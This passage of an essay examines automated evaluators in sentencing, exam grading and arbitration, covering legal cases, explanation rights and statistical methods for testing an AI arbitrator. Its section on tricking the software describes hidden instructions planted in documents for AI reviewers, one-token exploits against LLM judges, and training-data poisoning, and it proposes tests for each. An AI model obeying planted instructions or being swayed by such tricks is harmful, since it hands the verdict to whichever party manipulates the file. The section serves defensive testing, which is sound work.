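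The teachers lost the rest of their case. They argued that the scores were too biased and unstable to be a rational way to judge teaching, but the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools". The judge cited a Tennessee ruling that 68 percent confidence in such scores was enough to make their use rational. So the law gave Houston teachers some protection against miscalculated scores, but almost none against correctly calculated scores that measured teaching badly.

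The parties settled in October 2017 without a trial, after the judge had decided only that the claim about fair procedure could go forward (Education Week, 2017). According to the national teachers' union AFT, the district agreed to restrict its use of the scores and pay $237,000 towards the legal costs.

### Loomis: a secret score as one factor among several

The year before, in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court had allowed a judge to use a risk score calculated by a secret method in sentencing. Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing the police and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS, the commercial risk program, rated him high-risk on all three of its scales. The trial judge mentioned that rating when he ruled out probation, and sentenced Loomis to a total of six years in prison and five years of supervision.

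Loomis objected to the secrecy, but the court answered that he could check the facts that went into the scores, because his report listed 21 questions and answers, such as how often the police had arrested him. He had also seen the same scores as the judge and could argue that other evidence contradicted them. These safeguards protect a defendant against a wrong arrest count, but not against a program that gives arrests too much weight.

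The court limited how judges may use the score. They may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, or as the deciding factor in whether the person can be supervised safely in the community. They must also explain what else supports the sentence. Every report must carry written warnings, including that the method is secret, that some studies raised concerns about racial bias, and that nobody had yet validated the program on Wisconsin's population. In a separate opinion, Justice Shirley Abrahamson of the Wisconsin Supreme Court stressed that judges who consider such a score must meaningfully explain their reasoning on the record.

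Loomis lost because the trial judge said later that he would have imposed the same sentence without the score. The state supreme court accepted this and concluded that the judge had given the score little or no weight. That is hard to reconcile with the sentencing hearing, where the judge told Loomis that the risk assessment tools helped to show he was "extremely high risk". The judge may have been right that the sentence would have been the same, but neither he nor Loomis could test it. A judge who has seen a high score can find independent reasons for a severe sentence in a long criminal record.

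Houston's lawyers had also argued that the score was only one factor. Judge Smith didn't believe that a hearing officer could freely ignore it when the district's own targets depended on it. His approach is better because it takes into account what happens to an official who disagrees with the score. Wisconsin's corrections department expected its staff to disagree with COMPAS in about 10 percent of cases. If a court's judges almost never disagreed with it, the court's claim that the score was only one factor would be doubtful.

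### England's exam grades

In 2020 the pandemic stopped students in England from sitting A levels, the exams that decide most university places. Teachers submitted the grades they thought their students would have achieved, and ranked the students in each subject. Ofqual, the exams regulator, then used a statistical model to adjust the grades. The adjustments depended on each school's past results and on its 2020 students' results in earlier exams, as Ofqual's *Reflections on the summer symposium* (2020) had explained in July.

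The model lowered 39.1 percent of the 718,276 grades, left 58.7 percent unchanged and raised 2.2 percent, according to Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020). Most of the lowered ones fell by one grade, but Schools Week reported that 3.3 percent of all grades fell by two and 0.2 percent by three. Because most students take several subjects, the share of students with at least one changed grade was higher, at about 70 percent. For 92 percent of those students, every change was downward.

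Secrecy was a smaller problem here than in Houston. Ofqual had described its approach in advance and published the technical details on results day, too late for students to object. The larger problem was that a student's own work counted only through her teachers' ranking. A strong student at a school with a weak record could lose a grade because of how earlier students had performed, and no argument about her own essays would have been relevant to the calculation.

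The model was unreliable for small numbers, so students in very small classes kept their teachers' grades, which tended to be generous. About 8 percent of entries from private schools were in such classes, compared with 0.6 percent of entries from sixth-form colleges, the large state colleges for 16- to 18-year-olds. The share of grades at A or above rose by 5.4 percentage points on the previous year in private schools and by 0.2 points in sixth-form colleges. Ofqual compared similar students and found no evidence of systematic bias against disadvantaged ones, but that finding, even if correct, doesn't help a student whose own grade was wrong.

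On 17 August, four days after results day, the authorities gave every student the higher of the teacher's grade and the model's. This protected students the model had wrongly marked down, but it also kept teachers' overestimates. The share of grades at A or above was 12.9 percentage points higher than in 2019. Schools Week's *A-level results 2020* (2020) reports that Ofqual had warned of such a rise without the model and called such results "implausibly high". With no exam scripts to re-mark, Ofqual had no good way to correct individual mistakes, so it could only overrule the model for everyone.

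### The right to an explanation in Europe

European data protection law restricts decisions that a machine makes alone and that seriously affect someone. Where it allows them under a contract or with explicit consent, the person can demand human involvement, give her view and contest the result. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a credit agency makes such an automated decision when it produces a score that a bank relies on heavily. The German agency SCHUFA had argued that it only calculated scores and that banks decided whom to lend to.

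Under *SCHUFA*, the company that calculates a decisive score has duties to the person it scores. This closes a gap like the one in Houston, where the district made the decisions but didn't know how the scores worked, and the company that knew could say it hadn't fired anyone.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a phone company refused a customer a contract worth 10 euros a month after an automated credit check. The Court of Justice recognized a "genuine right to an explanation" of how such a system works. Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025) point out in *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* that the main purpose of this right is to let people contest the decision. The company must explain in plain terms which of the customer's data it used and how, for example by showing how different data would have changed the result. A complicated formula isn't enough. If the company claims a trade secret,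 it must show the disputed information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the customer may see.

The crew leader might learn from an explanation of this kind that the software would have accepted the 130 hours if the photographs had shown her crew at work. She would then know what evidence to look for, even if the explanation left out other influences on the software.

The data protection right covers only fully automated decisions. Metikoš and van Domselaar note that most automated systems used in courts assist judges rather than replace them, so the right does not cover them. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act is broader and lets a person who suffers a significant adverse decision based on a listed high-risk system ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The high-risk list includes systems that help judges and, as Euronews' *European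 Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025) mentions, systems that evaluate school exams.

It is less clear when people can start to rely on Article 86. The EU has postponed the main obligations for these systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. But *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, describes the postponement as covering sections 1 to 3 of chapter III, and Article 86 is in chapter IX. *Digital Omnibus AI*, by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, also warns against assuming that every deadline has moved. If the postponement covers only those sections, Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. An operator could reply that the rules defining a high-risk system are among those postponed, so no system yet counts as one. A person who wants an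 explanation now should ask for it under both laws.

None of these laws bans automatic marking of exams outright. England is stricter. Ofqual has held since 2024 that using AI as the only marker of a student's work breaks its rules, which require human judgment. The exam boards' joint council tells teachers that they may use AI to help mark coursework but remain responsible for the mark. These rules give a student someone to complain to, but they protect her from a wrong mark only if the human marker reads her work, and a teacher with 150 scripts and a column of suggested marks might not read every script.

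### Juries give no reasons either

In the United States and England, a jury of twelve strangers can send a person to prison for life after deliberating in secret, and it normally gives no reasons. Anyone who thinks an imposed verdict always needs reasons has to explain this practice.

American courts protect that secrecy even when jurors are accused of serious misconduct. In *Tanner v. United States* (1987), jurors reported that others on the jury had drunk heavily at lunch, taken drugs and slept through the afternoons of a fraud trial. The Supreme Court refused to let jurors testify about it because it doubted "that the jury system could survive such efforts to perfect it". Raz, by contrast, would have released the parties from a drunken arbitrator's award.

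In *Peña-Rodriguez v. Colorado* (2017), the Supreme Court made an exception to the rule against using jurors' testimony about their deliberations to challenge a verdict. Two jurors had said that a third argued for conviction because the defendant was Mexican. The Court held that a judge may consider such testimony if a juror made a clear statement indicating that he relied on racial stereotypes or hostility to convict. The exception does not cover prejudice that a juror keeps to himself.

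In *Taxquet v. Belgium* (2010), the European Court of Human Rights held that juries need not give reasons, but that a defendant must be able to understand the verdict. A Belgian jury had convicted Richard Taxquet of involvement in the murder of a government minister. The jury answered 32 questions from the judge, but only four concerned Taxquet, and those were too general to show which evidence had persuaded the jurors. The court found that precise questions and clear directions from the judge can make up for missing reasons, but that Taxquet had not received enough of either.

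So the jury has other protections in place of reasons, and an automated evaluator could copy some of them.

| What protects a defendant from a bad jury | Could an automated evaluator have it? |
|---|---|
| Lawyers can question possible jurors and remove some of them (mainly in the United States) | Yes, as tests for bias before use, if the person affected can see the results |
| The judge instructs the jury on the law in open court | Yes, the operator can publish its instructions, though the system may not follow them |
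| The defendant sees the evidence that the jury sees | Partly, because she can see the file but not what the system learned in training |
| The judge can put precise questions | Yes, and more cheaply than with a jury |
| Many people have to agree | Hardly, because copies of one model share its mistakes |
| A judge can overturn a conviction that the evidence can't support | Yes, if a person with that power reads the file |
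| The jury decides one case and goes home | No, the same system may decide thousands |

The last row matters most when a school system or a government imposes the evaluator. A juror who distrusts people who speak hesitantly may harm one defendant, but a marking system that undervalues an unusual essay style would do so in every school that uses it. A student who moved between those schools would have their work marked by the same system again.

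The reasons for keeping jury deliberations secret also apply poorly to software. Secrecy lets jurors speak frankly and protects them from angry relatives after the trial, and a model needs neither protection. An operator can also rerun a model in minutes with the defendant's ethnicity changed, which nobody can do with a jury, so refusing to run that test is much harder to defend than refusing to question jurors.

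An acquittal by a criminal jury is usually final, but a convicted person can appeal, so the state bears the risk of a wrongful acquittal. Other institutions could copy this arrangement. A school, for example, could let an automated pass stand and have a teacher read every failed paper. England's decision to award the higher of two grades had a similar effect, although it came after the harm was done.

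### Does an unexplained verdict wrong the person?

Metikoš and van Domselaar describe philosophical theories on which a chance to contest a verdict has value even if the verdict is accurate, because it treats the person as someone who can reason and answer for herself. A group of computing researchers makes a related argument about criminal justice in Santa Fe Institute's *Can courts safeguard fairness in an AI age?* (2025). They call an opaque system "an accuser the defendant cannot face", and say that critical decisions affecting constitutional rights should not depend on one.

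A defender of opaque systems can reply that considering someone's case is different from explaining the decision to them. An examiner who marks anonymous scripts never meets the students or discusses their answers with them, and few students find that disrespectful. They do expect someone to read the answers. The English grades did not meet that expectation, even though Ofqual published the method, whereas a secret system might in principle weigh every line of an essay. This reply works for low-stakes marking but is less convincing for the crew leader, because she may know something about the 130 hours that isn't in the file, and her case hasn't been properly considered if she is never asked.

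Other philosophers think critics hold machines to a double standard. Human judges can't fully explain their own decisions, and students rarely learn why two examiners would give the same essay different marks. *AI and the expert* (Ross, 2022) summarizes the debate. Zerilli and colleagues argue that many proposed rules demand more transparency from AI than we demand, or need to demand, from people. Günther and Kasirzadeh accept that the standards may differ but think a stricter one for AI is appropriate.

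There are good reasons to treat automated evaluators somewhat differently from human judges. People know from long experience how other people go wrong, so they know to ask whether a judge was tired or has a relative at the company. An automated evaluator may fail on a file that any clerk would find easy, for reasons nobody thought to look for. A single flaw can also affect everyone it judges. But these differences mostly justify testing machines more thoroughly, and a longer explanation from the machine wouldn't necessarily help.

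Ross prefers to compare AI with experts. Most people can't follow the reasoning behind a medical specialist's advice or a hurricane forecast, but they can reasonably rely on both. She thinks people want transparency mainly as a sign that a system is trustworthy, and that they could establish trustworthiness in other ways.

The comparison with human specialists is imperfect because another specialist can usually follow the first one's reasoning and may publicly disagree with it, while there may be nobody who can do this for a large neural network. People then have to rely more on its record, and good records are hard to get for the verdicts that people most want to contest. No later event shows whether an essay deserved four points, in the way that the weather soon shows whether a hurricane forecast was right. A court that imprisons a man because he seems likely to reoffend doesn't find out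 what he would have done if he had been free.

### What makes people feel fairly treated

In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) gave Americans descriptions of legal proceedings and varied whether the judge was a person or an AI system, whether the affected party got a hearing, and whether people could interpret the decision. Participants rated the human judge as fairer. A hearing and an interpretable decision both improved the AI judge's ratings, and in some comparisons participants rated the AI judge as no less fair than a human judge.

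People's preference for the human judge seemed to stem more from doubts about whether the AI would decide accurately and consider the case thoroughly than from doubts about whether the party could express an opinion. If that is right, a good track record might reassure people more than a greater chance to speak would. However, the participants read about invented cases, and someone who has lost her own benefits may react differently.

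Explanations have had less consistent effects. In *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018) showed people automated decisions about matters such as loans and insurance, with different styles of explanation. The style affected participants' reactions mainly when they could compare several. Those who saw only one, as most applicants would, reacted more to the situation than to the explanation.

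An operator could also exploit the effect. In a small study, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) found that explanations with no real information in them produced about as much trust as genuine ones. A benefits office could therefore raise its satisfaction scores by sending polite letters that would never help anyone find a mistake. Surveys of this kind are useful for designing a hearing that people will use, but they are poor evidence that the hearing is fair, because fairness depends on whether the hearing can change a wrong result.

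### Should courts defer to agencies that audit their systems?

US federal agencies have reported 3,611 uses of AI, 445 of them high-impact, according to *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026). Judges can't examine each system in depth. The Wisconsin court said it was in no position to judge the scientific reliability of the research on COMPAS. Caputo therefore proposes "deference to audit", under which courts would check whether an agency had audited its AI system against set standards of accuracy, quality and fairness, instead of deferring to the agency's general expertise.

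Two other proposals support this one. Each system would have a file documenting its purpose, tests, monitoring and versions. The agency would also have to repeat a public procedure after any sufficiently important change to the model, as if it had changed the rule that the model applies. Caputo expects the total burden to fall, because one good audit can serve many decisions.

The idea would have improved some of the earlier cases. Houston's school district had never checked its scores, so it would have earned no deference. Wisconsin would have had a reason to validate COMPAS on its own population before another defendant challenged it. Agencies today can often satisfy a court with a long paper trail, but an audit of results would at least test whether the system works.

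England's exam grading is the difficult case for the proposal. Ofqual tested its model, published the method and checked the results for bias against disadvantaged groups. The model might well have passed an audit, and many students would still have had grades that nobody could justify to them individually. An audit measures how often a system errs but rarely identifies the people it got wrong. If a benefits system is right in 98 percent of 10,000 decisions, 200 people get wrong decisions, and being told the accuracy rate won't help them find out that theirs were wrong.

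Courts could reasonably defer to a good audit on whether an agency may use a system. They should be much slower to defer when someone points to a particular mistake in her own case, because the audit did not cover her case. How much they should defer also depends heavily on who sets the standards. If an agency wrote its own test and hired its own auditor, the court would have to trust the agency's choice of both.

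### A term for the crew leader

The building companies can't get the crew leader's consent to a finding about her after the event, and her employer's consent would not be a substitute for hers. They add a ninth term to their agreement. The arbitrator may not find that a named person acted dishonestly unless that person has received the accusation and the documents behind it, and has had ten days to reply directly to the arbitrator. The arbitrator leaves out such a finding if she can decide the case without it, for instance because the file supports only 270 hours whoever is to blame.

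The arbitrator sends the crew leader the list of 130 disputed hours. She replies that her crew spent them in the subcontractor's workshop, five miles from the site, cutting parts for the extra stairwell, and that nobody was taking photographs there.

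## Testing an evaluator without reading its reasoning

If the crew leader is right, the software treated photographs of an empty site as proof that nobody was working. Neither one bad finding nor an explanation of one verdict would show whether the software often makes that mistake. Suppose the two companies refuse to let 40,000 dollars depend on the software until the provider has tested it on other construction claims. Nobody has to see inside the software to do this. The provider gathers a set of claims, has people decide them, and counts how often the software reaches a different result. It then runs the same claims again, alters details in them, and finally tries to trick the software.

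### Choosing the cases and the panel

The claims should resemble the ones that the software will decide. If the provider chooses them, it may pick the ones in its brochure, so the companies ask for a random sample of all the documents-only construction claims it can obtain from the past three years. They exclude any claim that the developers used in training, because the model may have memorized the result. It may also have memorized published decisions. For *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) built a test from American appeal decisions and changed the names of the people and companies, because the models had almost certainly been trained on the originals.

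Three construction lawyers then decide each claim, using the same file and questions that the software receives. They work separately and don't see the software's verdict, since a lawyer who has already read "40,000 dollars" may search the emails for support for that figure. The majority view is the panel's verdict. A panel costs more than using the original awards, but an award records what one arbitrator decided, perhaps after hearing evidence that is no longer in the file.

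### What 32 disagreements in 400 cases mean

The software and the panel pick different winners in 32 of 400 claims. Their raw agreement, the share of claims in which they pick the same winner, is therefore 368 out of 400, or 92 percent.

Another 400 claims would have produced a slightly different number. A 95 percent confidence interval shows how far the true rate could plausibly be from the observed one, and the Wilson interval is a version that works well for small percentages. If *p* is the observed rate, *n* the number of cases and *z* = 1.96, its two ends are

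(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

With *p* = 0.08 and *n* = 400, this gives about 5.7 to 11.1 percent. The provider can't honestly advertise a rate of 5 percent on this evidence, and a careful buyer would plan for 11 percent. The interval accounts only for random sampling error, not for a sample that leaves out the hardest claims.

Raw agreement can also flatter an evaluator when one side usually wins. If the panel finds for the claimant 70 percent of the time, a program that always found for the claimant would agree with it in 70 percent of cases without reading anything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

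κ = (*p_o* − *p_e*) / (1 − *p_e*)

Here *p_o* is raw agreement, and *p_e* is the agreement that chance alone would produce if each side kept its overall rates. If the software and the panel each find for the claimant 70 percent of the time, by chance they would both find for the claimant in 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 of cases and both find against in 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Chance agreement is the sum, 0.58. With raw agreement of 0.92, kappa is (0.92 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58), or 0.81. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the program that always favours the claimant.

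Kappa depends heavily on how often each side wins. If claimants won 95 percent of the time, the same 92 percent agreement would give a kappa of only 0.16. A vendor that quotes a kappa should therefore also give the raw agreement and the share of cases that each side won.

Neither statistic shows which side the disagreements hurt. In this test the software and the panel each find for the claimant in 280 cases, so the 32 disagreements must split evenly, with 16 claimants losing cases the panel would have them win and 16 winning cases it would have them lose. The software's overall tilt relative to the panel is therefore zero, with a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. The subcontractor could tolerate a tilt of about 8 points before it cancelled the saving from using the software, so these figures look good enough to justify signing.

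### How often would another expert differ?

The 8 percent measures disagreement with the panel, which also makes mistakes, so it is not the evaluator's error rate. If each lawyer on the panel is right 85 percent of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority is right about 94 percent of the time. An evaluator that never made a mistake would then still disagree with the panel in about 6 percent of cases.

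The 8 percent is meaningful only when compared with how often a qualified person differs from the same panel. The provider can measure this by having two more construction lawyers decide the same claims. Neither may be a panel member, because a member's own vote counts towards the majority and would inflate her agreement with it. If these lawyers differ from the panel in 10 percent of claims, the software is roughly as good as the people it would replace. If they differ in 2 percent, the software disagrees with the panel four times as often as they do, and the companies should probably not use it. It also helps to separate the claims that split the panel from the unanimous ones, because differing from three lawyers who independently reached the same answer is a worse sign than siding with one of them against the other two.

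Research on exam marking has begun to make this comparison. In *Grading Machines*, Cope, Frankenreiter and colleagues (2025) had language models regrade final exams in four subjects from leading American law schools. With a detailed rubric, the models' marks correlated with the professor's at up to 0.93, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. One of the models was GPT-5, according to University of Minnesota Law School's *Prof. Daniel Schwarcz Interviewed by All AI News About Use of AI* (2026). A school can hardly expect a machine to match a professor's marks more closely than the professor would when regrading the same exams some time later, and the models sometimes came close to that level, according to University of Chicago Law School's *Can AI Grade Exams Better Than a Law Professor?*

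However, scores can correlate closely without agreeing. An evaluator that took 10 points off every script would correlate perfectly with the professor and still fail students who had narrowly passed, so a school should also count how many grades change. The 0.93 was the best result rather than a typical one, and professors had written both the exams and the rubrics. Schwarcz, one of the researchers, told Artificial Lawyer in *AI Can Grade Law School Exams About As Well As Professors* (2025) that nobody yet knows whether AI grades exams as reliably as people do. GPT-4o also had marking criteria for the Polish procurement exam but marked it very badly, so a good result on one exam is not much evidence about another.

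### Running the same file again

In the easiest test, which needs no panel, the provider sends the software the same file many times and counts how often the winner changes. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme did this with 500 federal appeals in which the judges had split two to one. They reduced each case to three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side, then asked each of three models 20 times who should win, using the settings that should make the answers most repeatable. Claude 3.5's answer changed in 10.6 percent of the cases, GPT-4o's in 43.0 percent and Gemini 1.5's in 50.4 percent.

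A legal expert then read pairs of opposite answers from the same model and found no unsound analysis in any of them, only differences in the weight given to the arguments. A losing party who read only its own award would therefore have found nothing wrong with it.

These percentages don't apply to ordinary claims judged by current systems, because the models are old and the researchers chose hard cases. People are also inconsistent. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* compared the sentences that GPT, Gemini and Claude gave the defendants in two fictional cases of rape and violence with those given by 123 retired judges. The models' sentences varied less, partly because repeated answers from a few models have more in common than answers from 123 people.

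Three runs are too few to test whether an evaluator consistently picks the same winner. If it picks a different winner one time in ten, all three runs will still produce the same winner about 73 percent of the time, and the test will miss the inconsistency. With twenty runs, this happens only about 12 percent of the time.

Virginia's highest court removed a judge, James Shull, from the bench after he decided a child custody question by tossing a coin. According to University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the Chicago law professor Eric Posner accepted in an April 2026 lecture that some cases come down to something similar. He would still rather have a person than a language model toss the coin, because people could then argue about the result. Two companies in a close dispute over money may care less than he does about who decides, but they should care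 a great deal if one of them can rerun the model until it wins. They can prevent this by agreeing on a single run, or on the majority of an odd number of runs. Using a majority reduces the effect of chance but doesn't remove any bias that all the runs share.

### Changing the file

An evaluator can be perfectly consistent and still respond to the wrong things. To check for this, the provider alters the files, making some changes that should not affect the verdict and others that should be able to reverse it.

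| Change to the file | What a sound evaluator does | What a failure reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the two companies' names but leave the facts | Finds for the same side of the dispute | A preference for a name, or for what the name suggests about the company |
| Put the contractor's response before the claim | Gives the same verdict | An advantage for whoever comes first or last |
| Pad one side's statement with repetition | Gives the same verdict | A reward for length |
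| Remove the only email that could count as an order | Rejects a claim that it had accepted because of that email | A verdict that doesn't depend on the main evidence |
| Hide an instruction in one side's PDF | Ignores the instruction | A way for either side to control the verdict |

The provider has to run each version several times. If the subcontractor wins 18 of 20 runs on the original file and 17 of 20 after the provider swaps the names, the difference is probably ordinary variation between runs, but a drop to 6 would need an explanation. Language models have failed such tests badly. In one case, swapping the date labels on two texts changed which one they preferred. People fail them too. Law professors, for example, give higher grades to longer answers.

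In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that other researchers had already given to 31 US federal judges. Its four versions varied whether the defendant was sympathetic or unsympathetic and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, and sympathy did not. The judges showed the opposite pattern, while law students in the same experiment decided much as GPT-4o did. Rewording the instructions did not make the model decide like a judge.

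Their second study, *Silicon Formalism*, used AI models to repeat an experiment in which 61 federal judges had to choose which state's law applied to a car accident. The eight versions of the case varied the legal test, the accident site and which party was more sympathetic. GPT-5 applied the correct law every time, compared with 52 percent of the time for the judges. Of the other models, only Gemini 3 Pro reached 100 percent, according to *AI jako soudce*, a report in the Czech trade magazine Computertrends. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 92 percent, o4-mini 79, Llama 4 Maverick 75, and both Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1 got 50. Which party was more sympathetic did not significantly affect the decisions of GPT-5 or the judges.

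The judges' score probably understates how well they did. The Wyoming versions used a plain rule, under which the law of the place of the accident applies. The South Dakota versions used a looser standard, under which the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the case applies. The original researchers took this to mean the state where both parties lived, so any judge who weighed the connections differently counted as wrong. A French account, *OpenAI GPT-5 surpasse les juges fédéraux dans une expérience de raisonnement juridique*, mentions another weakness that the original researchers had acknowledged. The plain rule always pointed to one kind of state and the loose standard to the other, so nobody can tell whether the judges disliked the kind of test or its result.

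Posner and Saran argue that a judge who departs from a rule may be avoiding a bad outcome, and they don't conclude that GPT-5 is the better judge. The bankruptcy judge Cynthia Norton quotes their remark that GPT's matching the students is a clue that it did worse, unless students judge better than professionals. That clue seems weak, since students may follow the law more closely only because nobody has yet taught them to do otherwise. Whether strictness is a fault depends on the dispute. Two companies that negotiated a price of 100 dollars an hour probably want an evaluator that applies it, but someone who missed a deadline for disability benefits because she was in hospital probably doesn't want one that applies the deadline as strictly.

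The test has to use exactly the instructions that the agreement names, because different instructions can change the verdict. *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) compared three language models with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. When told to follow the law, the models largely ignored justice, and when told to decide justly, they disregarded the legal rules, whereas people balanced the two. Adding the words "reach a fair result" to the building companies' instructions could therefore change who wins.

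### Trying to trick the software

A company with money at stake may go beyond padding its statement and try to trick the evaluator. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei reported finding hidden instructions in 17 academic papers, some in white type on a white page, telling any AI reviewer to give a positive review. An evaluator can also be fooled without instructions. Yulai Zhao and colleagues, in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), found that language models checking answers against a correct one would sometimes accept a reply that contained only a colon, or only the words "Thought process:".

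The provider can imitate such attacks. It takes 50 files in which the software found against the claimant, and adds a line to the claimant's documents in each one telling the software to find for the claimant. The line might be in white type, in the margin of a photograph or inside a forwarded email. If eight verdicts reverse, and rerunning the unaltered files reverses only one, the attack works. If none reverse, the companies should still keep the clause in their agreement that forbids hidden instructions, because the Wilson interval for 0 out of 50 runs up to about 7 percent and the test covers only the tricks that somebody thought of.

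An attacker can also act much earlier, by corrupting the material that language models learn from. Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT Replace Judges?* quotes a speaker who described research on this by Google staff. She said that someone could plant a false fact by buying expired web domains for as little as 60 dollars. A subcontractor with one claim would hardly bother, but an industry might if it wanted models to treat a certain kind of extra work as always included in the price. Tests on altered files would not reveal the corruption, because every version of the file would go to the same corrupted model.

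### After an update

These results apply only to the version of the software that the provider tested. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 50 percent in the car accident experiment and its successor GPT-5 scored 100, but a new version can also score lower than the old one. Models can also differ on questions without a correct answer. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes an experiment in which five AI systems made 158,388 decisions about whether someone should break a contract when a more profitable offer comes along and the other side will receive full compensation. In the basic version, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract every time, and Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9 percent of the time.

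The companies would not learn of such a difference from a general legal benchmark. In October 2026 the top three models on Vals AI's *LegalBench* (2026), a collection of legal reasoning tasks, scored within 0.3 percentage points of each other, at a little over 88 percent. Models with such similar scores could still disagree about whether "fine by me if the price covers it" is an order.

When the provider changes the model, it should therefore run the same 400 claims again and compare the verdicts case by case. Suppose the new version also differs from the panel in 32 cases, but only 10 of these are the same as before. The agreement rate hasn't changed, yet 44 claims now have a different winner. The provider should also add some new claims each time, because developers who keep adjusting a system to do well on one set of cases may improve it only on those.

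### Can a good record replace an explanation?

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that, at least in medicine, testing can justify relying on a system without understanding how it works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone understood its mechanism, and they prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder although its mechanism is still uncertain. They had good evidence that these drugs helped patients. London also pointed out that medical theories about mechanisms have often turned out to be wrong. Preferring a less accurate system because it comes with an explanation could therefore harm people.

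Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma made a related argument in 2021. On their view, computational reliabilism, a doctor has good grounds to believe an algorithm's result if the process that produced it is usually correct, even if nobody can follow that process. Evidence that the process is reliable includes technical checks of the software, stable results under changed conditions, a history of successes and failures, and expert judgment. But they distinguish believing a result from acting on it, so a doctor who trusts a diagnosis still has to ask whether the treatment suits the patient.

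These arguments are a strong reply to anyone who would reject an evaluator only because it is opaque. But the test of the arbitration software measures agreement with three lawyers, which in some disputes is a poor substitute for the right answer. A drug trial doesn't have this problem, because whether patients recover doesn't depend on what the researchers think.

### When nobody agrees on the answer

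In *Generative Misinterpretation*, Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein argue that no experiment can validate the use of language models to interpret legal texts, because "there is no accessible source of ground truth for legal meaning". If they are right, a kappa of 0.81 shows only that the software's interpretations closely match those of lawyers.

Arbel and Hoffman (2026), in *Generative Gap Filling*, created test cases with known answers by hiding a term that the parties had negotiated in a real contract. They then asked readers to predict the term from the rest of the contract. Laypeople were right about half the time, twice the rate expected by chance. Experienced lawyers were right 59 percent of the time, and language models 88 percent. When Arbel and Hoffman rewrote other parts of a contract, the models' predictions changed too, so the models were not just reciting standard terms.

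The building companies could borrow the method by having the provider hide the clause on extra work in 100 old subcontracts and check whether the software can predict it. However, the models in the experiment were nearly perfect on normal hidden terms but right only about 60 percent of the time on unusual ones. They still beat the lawyers on the unusual terms, but an evaluator that tends to predict the usual term would hurt the companies that bargained for something different. The experiment also tests only whether a reader can work out what the parties wrote, so it can't settle what is fair when they deliberately left something open.

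Grades and criminal sentences have no single correct answer. Posner thinks every exam has a distribution of reasonable grades, and the sentencing study had to use the judges' average as its benchmark. One option is to ask experts which of two answers is better. In a study by Salinas (2026), each law professor made about 150 to 200 such comparisons between answers from instructors and from language models. On average, the professors preferred Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers to the instructors' about 76 percent of the time. The researchers also measured length, structure, tone and other features of style to see how much of the preference these could explain.

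Another option is to check whether the evaluator's awards stay within the range that experts would accept, but the test should also compare its average award over many claims with the panel's, because a consistent bias can stay within that range. Suppose the timesheets in a typical claim support anything from 250 to 400 hours. If an evaluator always awarded 390, no single award would look wrong. But if the panel's awards average 325 hours, the evaluator costs contractors 6,500 dollars more per claim than the panel would.

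### When the past was wrong

An evaluator tested against past decisions can score well by repeating the mistakes in them. Pollack, Daillak and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in kidney transplants in *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?*. Nearly 30 percent of the kidneys that American surgeons recover from dead donors never reach a patient, partly because the kidneys deteriorate while one hospital after another turns them down. The best version of a model trained on past offers was right about 81 percent of the time when predicting which kidneys hospitals would turn down. But a hospital may have refused a usable kidney, and the model would learn to treat that refusal as evidence that the kidney was unusable.

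Pollack and colleagues therefore had an AI agent compare 113 of the learned rules with the medical literature and flag those that deserved a second look. They could do this because they had chosen models whose rules people can read. The building companies have no such rules to check. If arbitrators used to disbelieve small firms, software trained on their awards would reproduce that pattern and score well for it when tested against those awards.

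A new panel helps only if its members don't share the old prejudice. NYU Shanghai's *Large Language Models as Jurors* describes an experiment in which models decided sexual assault cases more consistently than human jurors but showed the same psychological biases. In a comparison with a human panel, that shared bias would have counted as agreement. The altered files are more useful for detecting shared bias because they don't depend on anyone's verdict being right. If a claim succeeds under a national builder's name and fails under a family firm's, the evaluator is biased even if every lawyer on the panel agrees with both results.

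### When one mistake repeats

At a disagreement rate of 8 percent, the panel would have decided 800 of 10,000 disputes differently. If a different arbitrator had decided each dispute, those 800 verdicts would probably be scattered among all kinds of parties. A single system could concentrate them in one type of claim and still have the same overall disagreement rate.

Using several models provides less protection than it seems to. In Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's experiment, GPT-4o agreed with the court in 54 percent of cases and Claude 3.5 in 53 percent. If their errors had been unrelated, the two models would have agreed with each other in about half the cases, but they agreed in 79 percent. Some of this agreement may come from summaries that made one side's case look stronger. Similar training is another likely cause, and if so, a second model would often repeat the first one's mistake.

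A rare type of claim may not appear in the test. If one claim in 500 involves a contract in two languages, a random sample of 400 has a 45 percent chance of containing none of them, although 10,000 disputes would include about 20. The provider should therefore add extra cases of any type it has reason to worry about, and report the results for each type separately.

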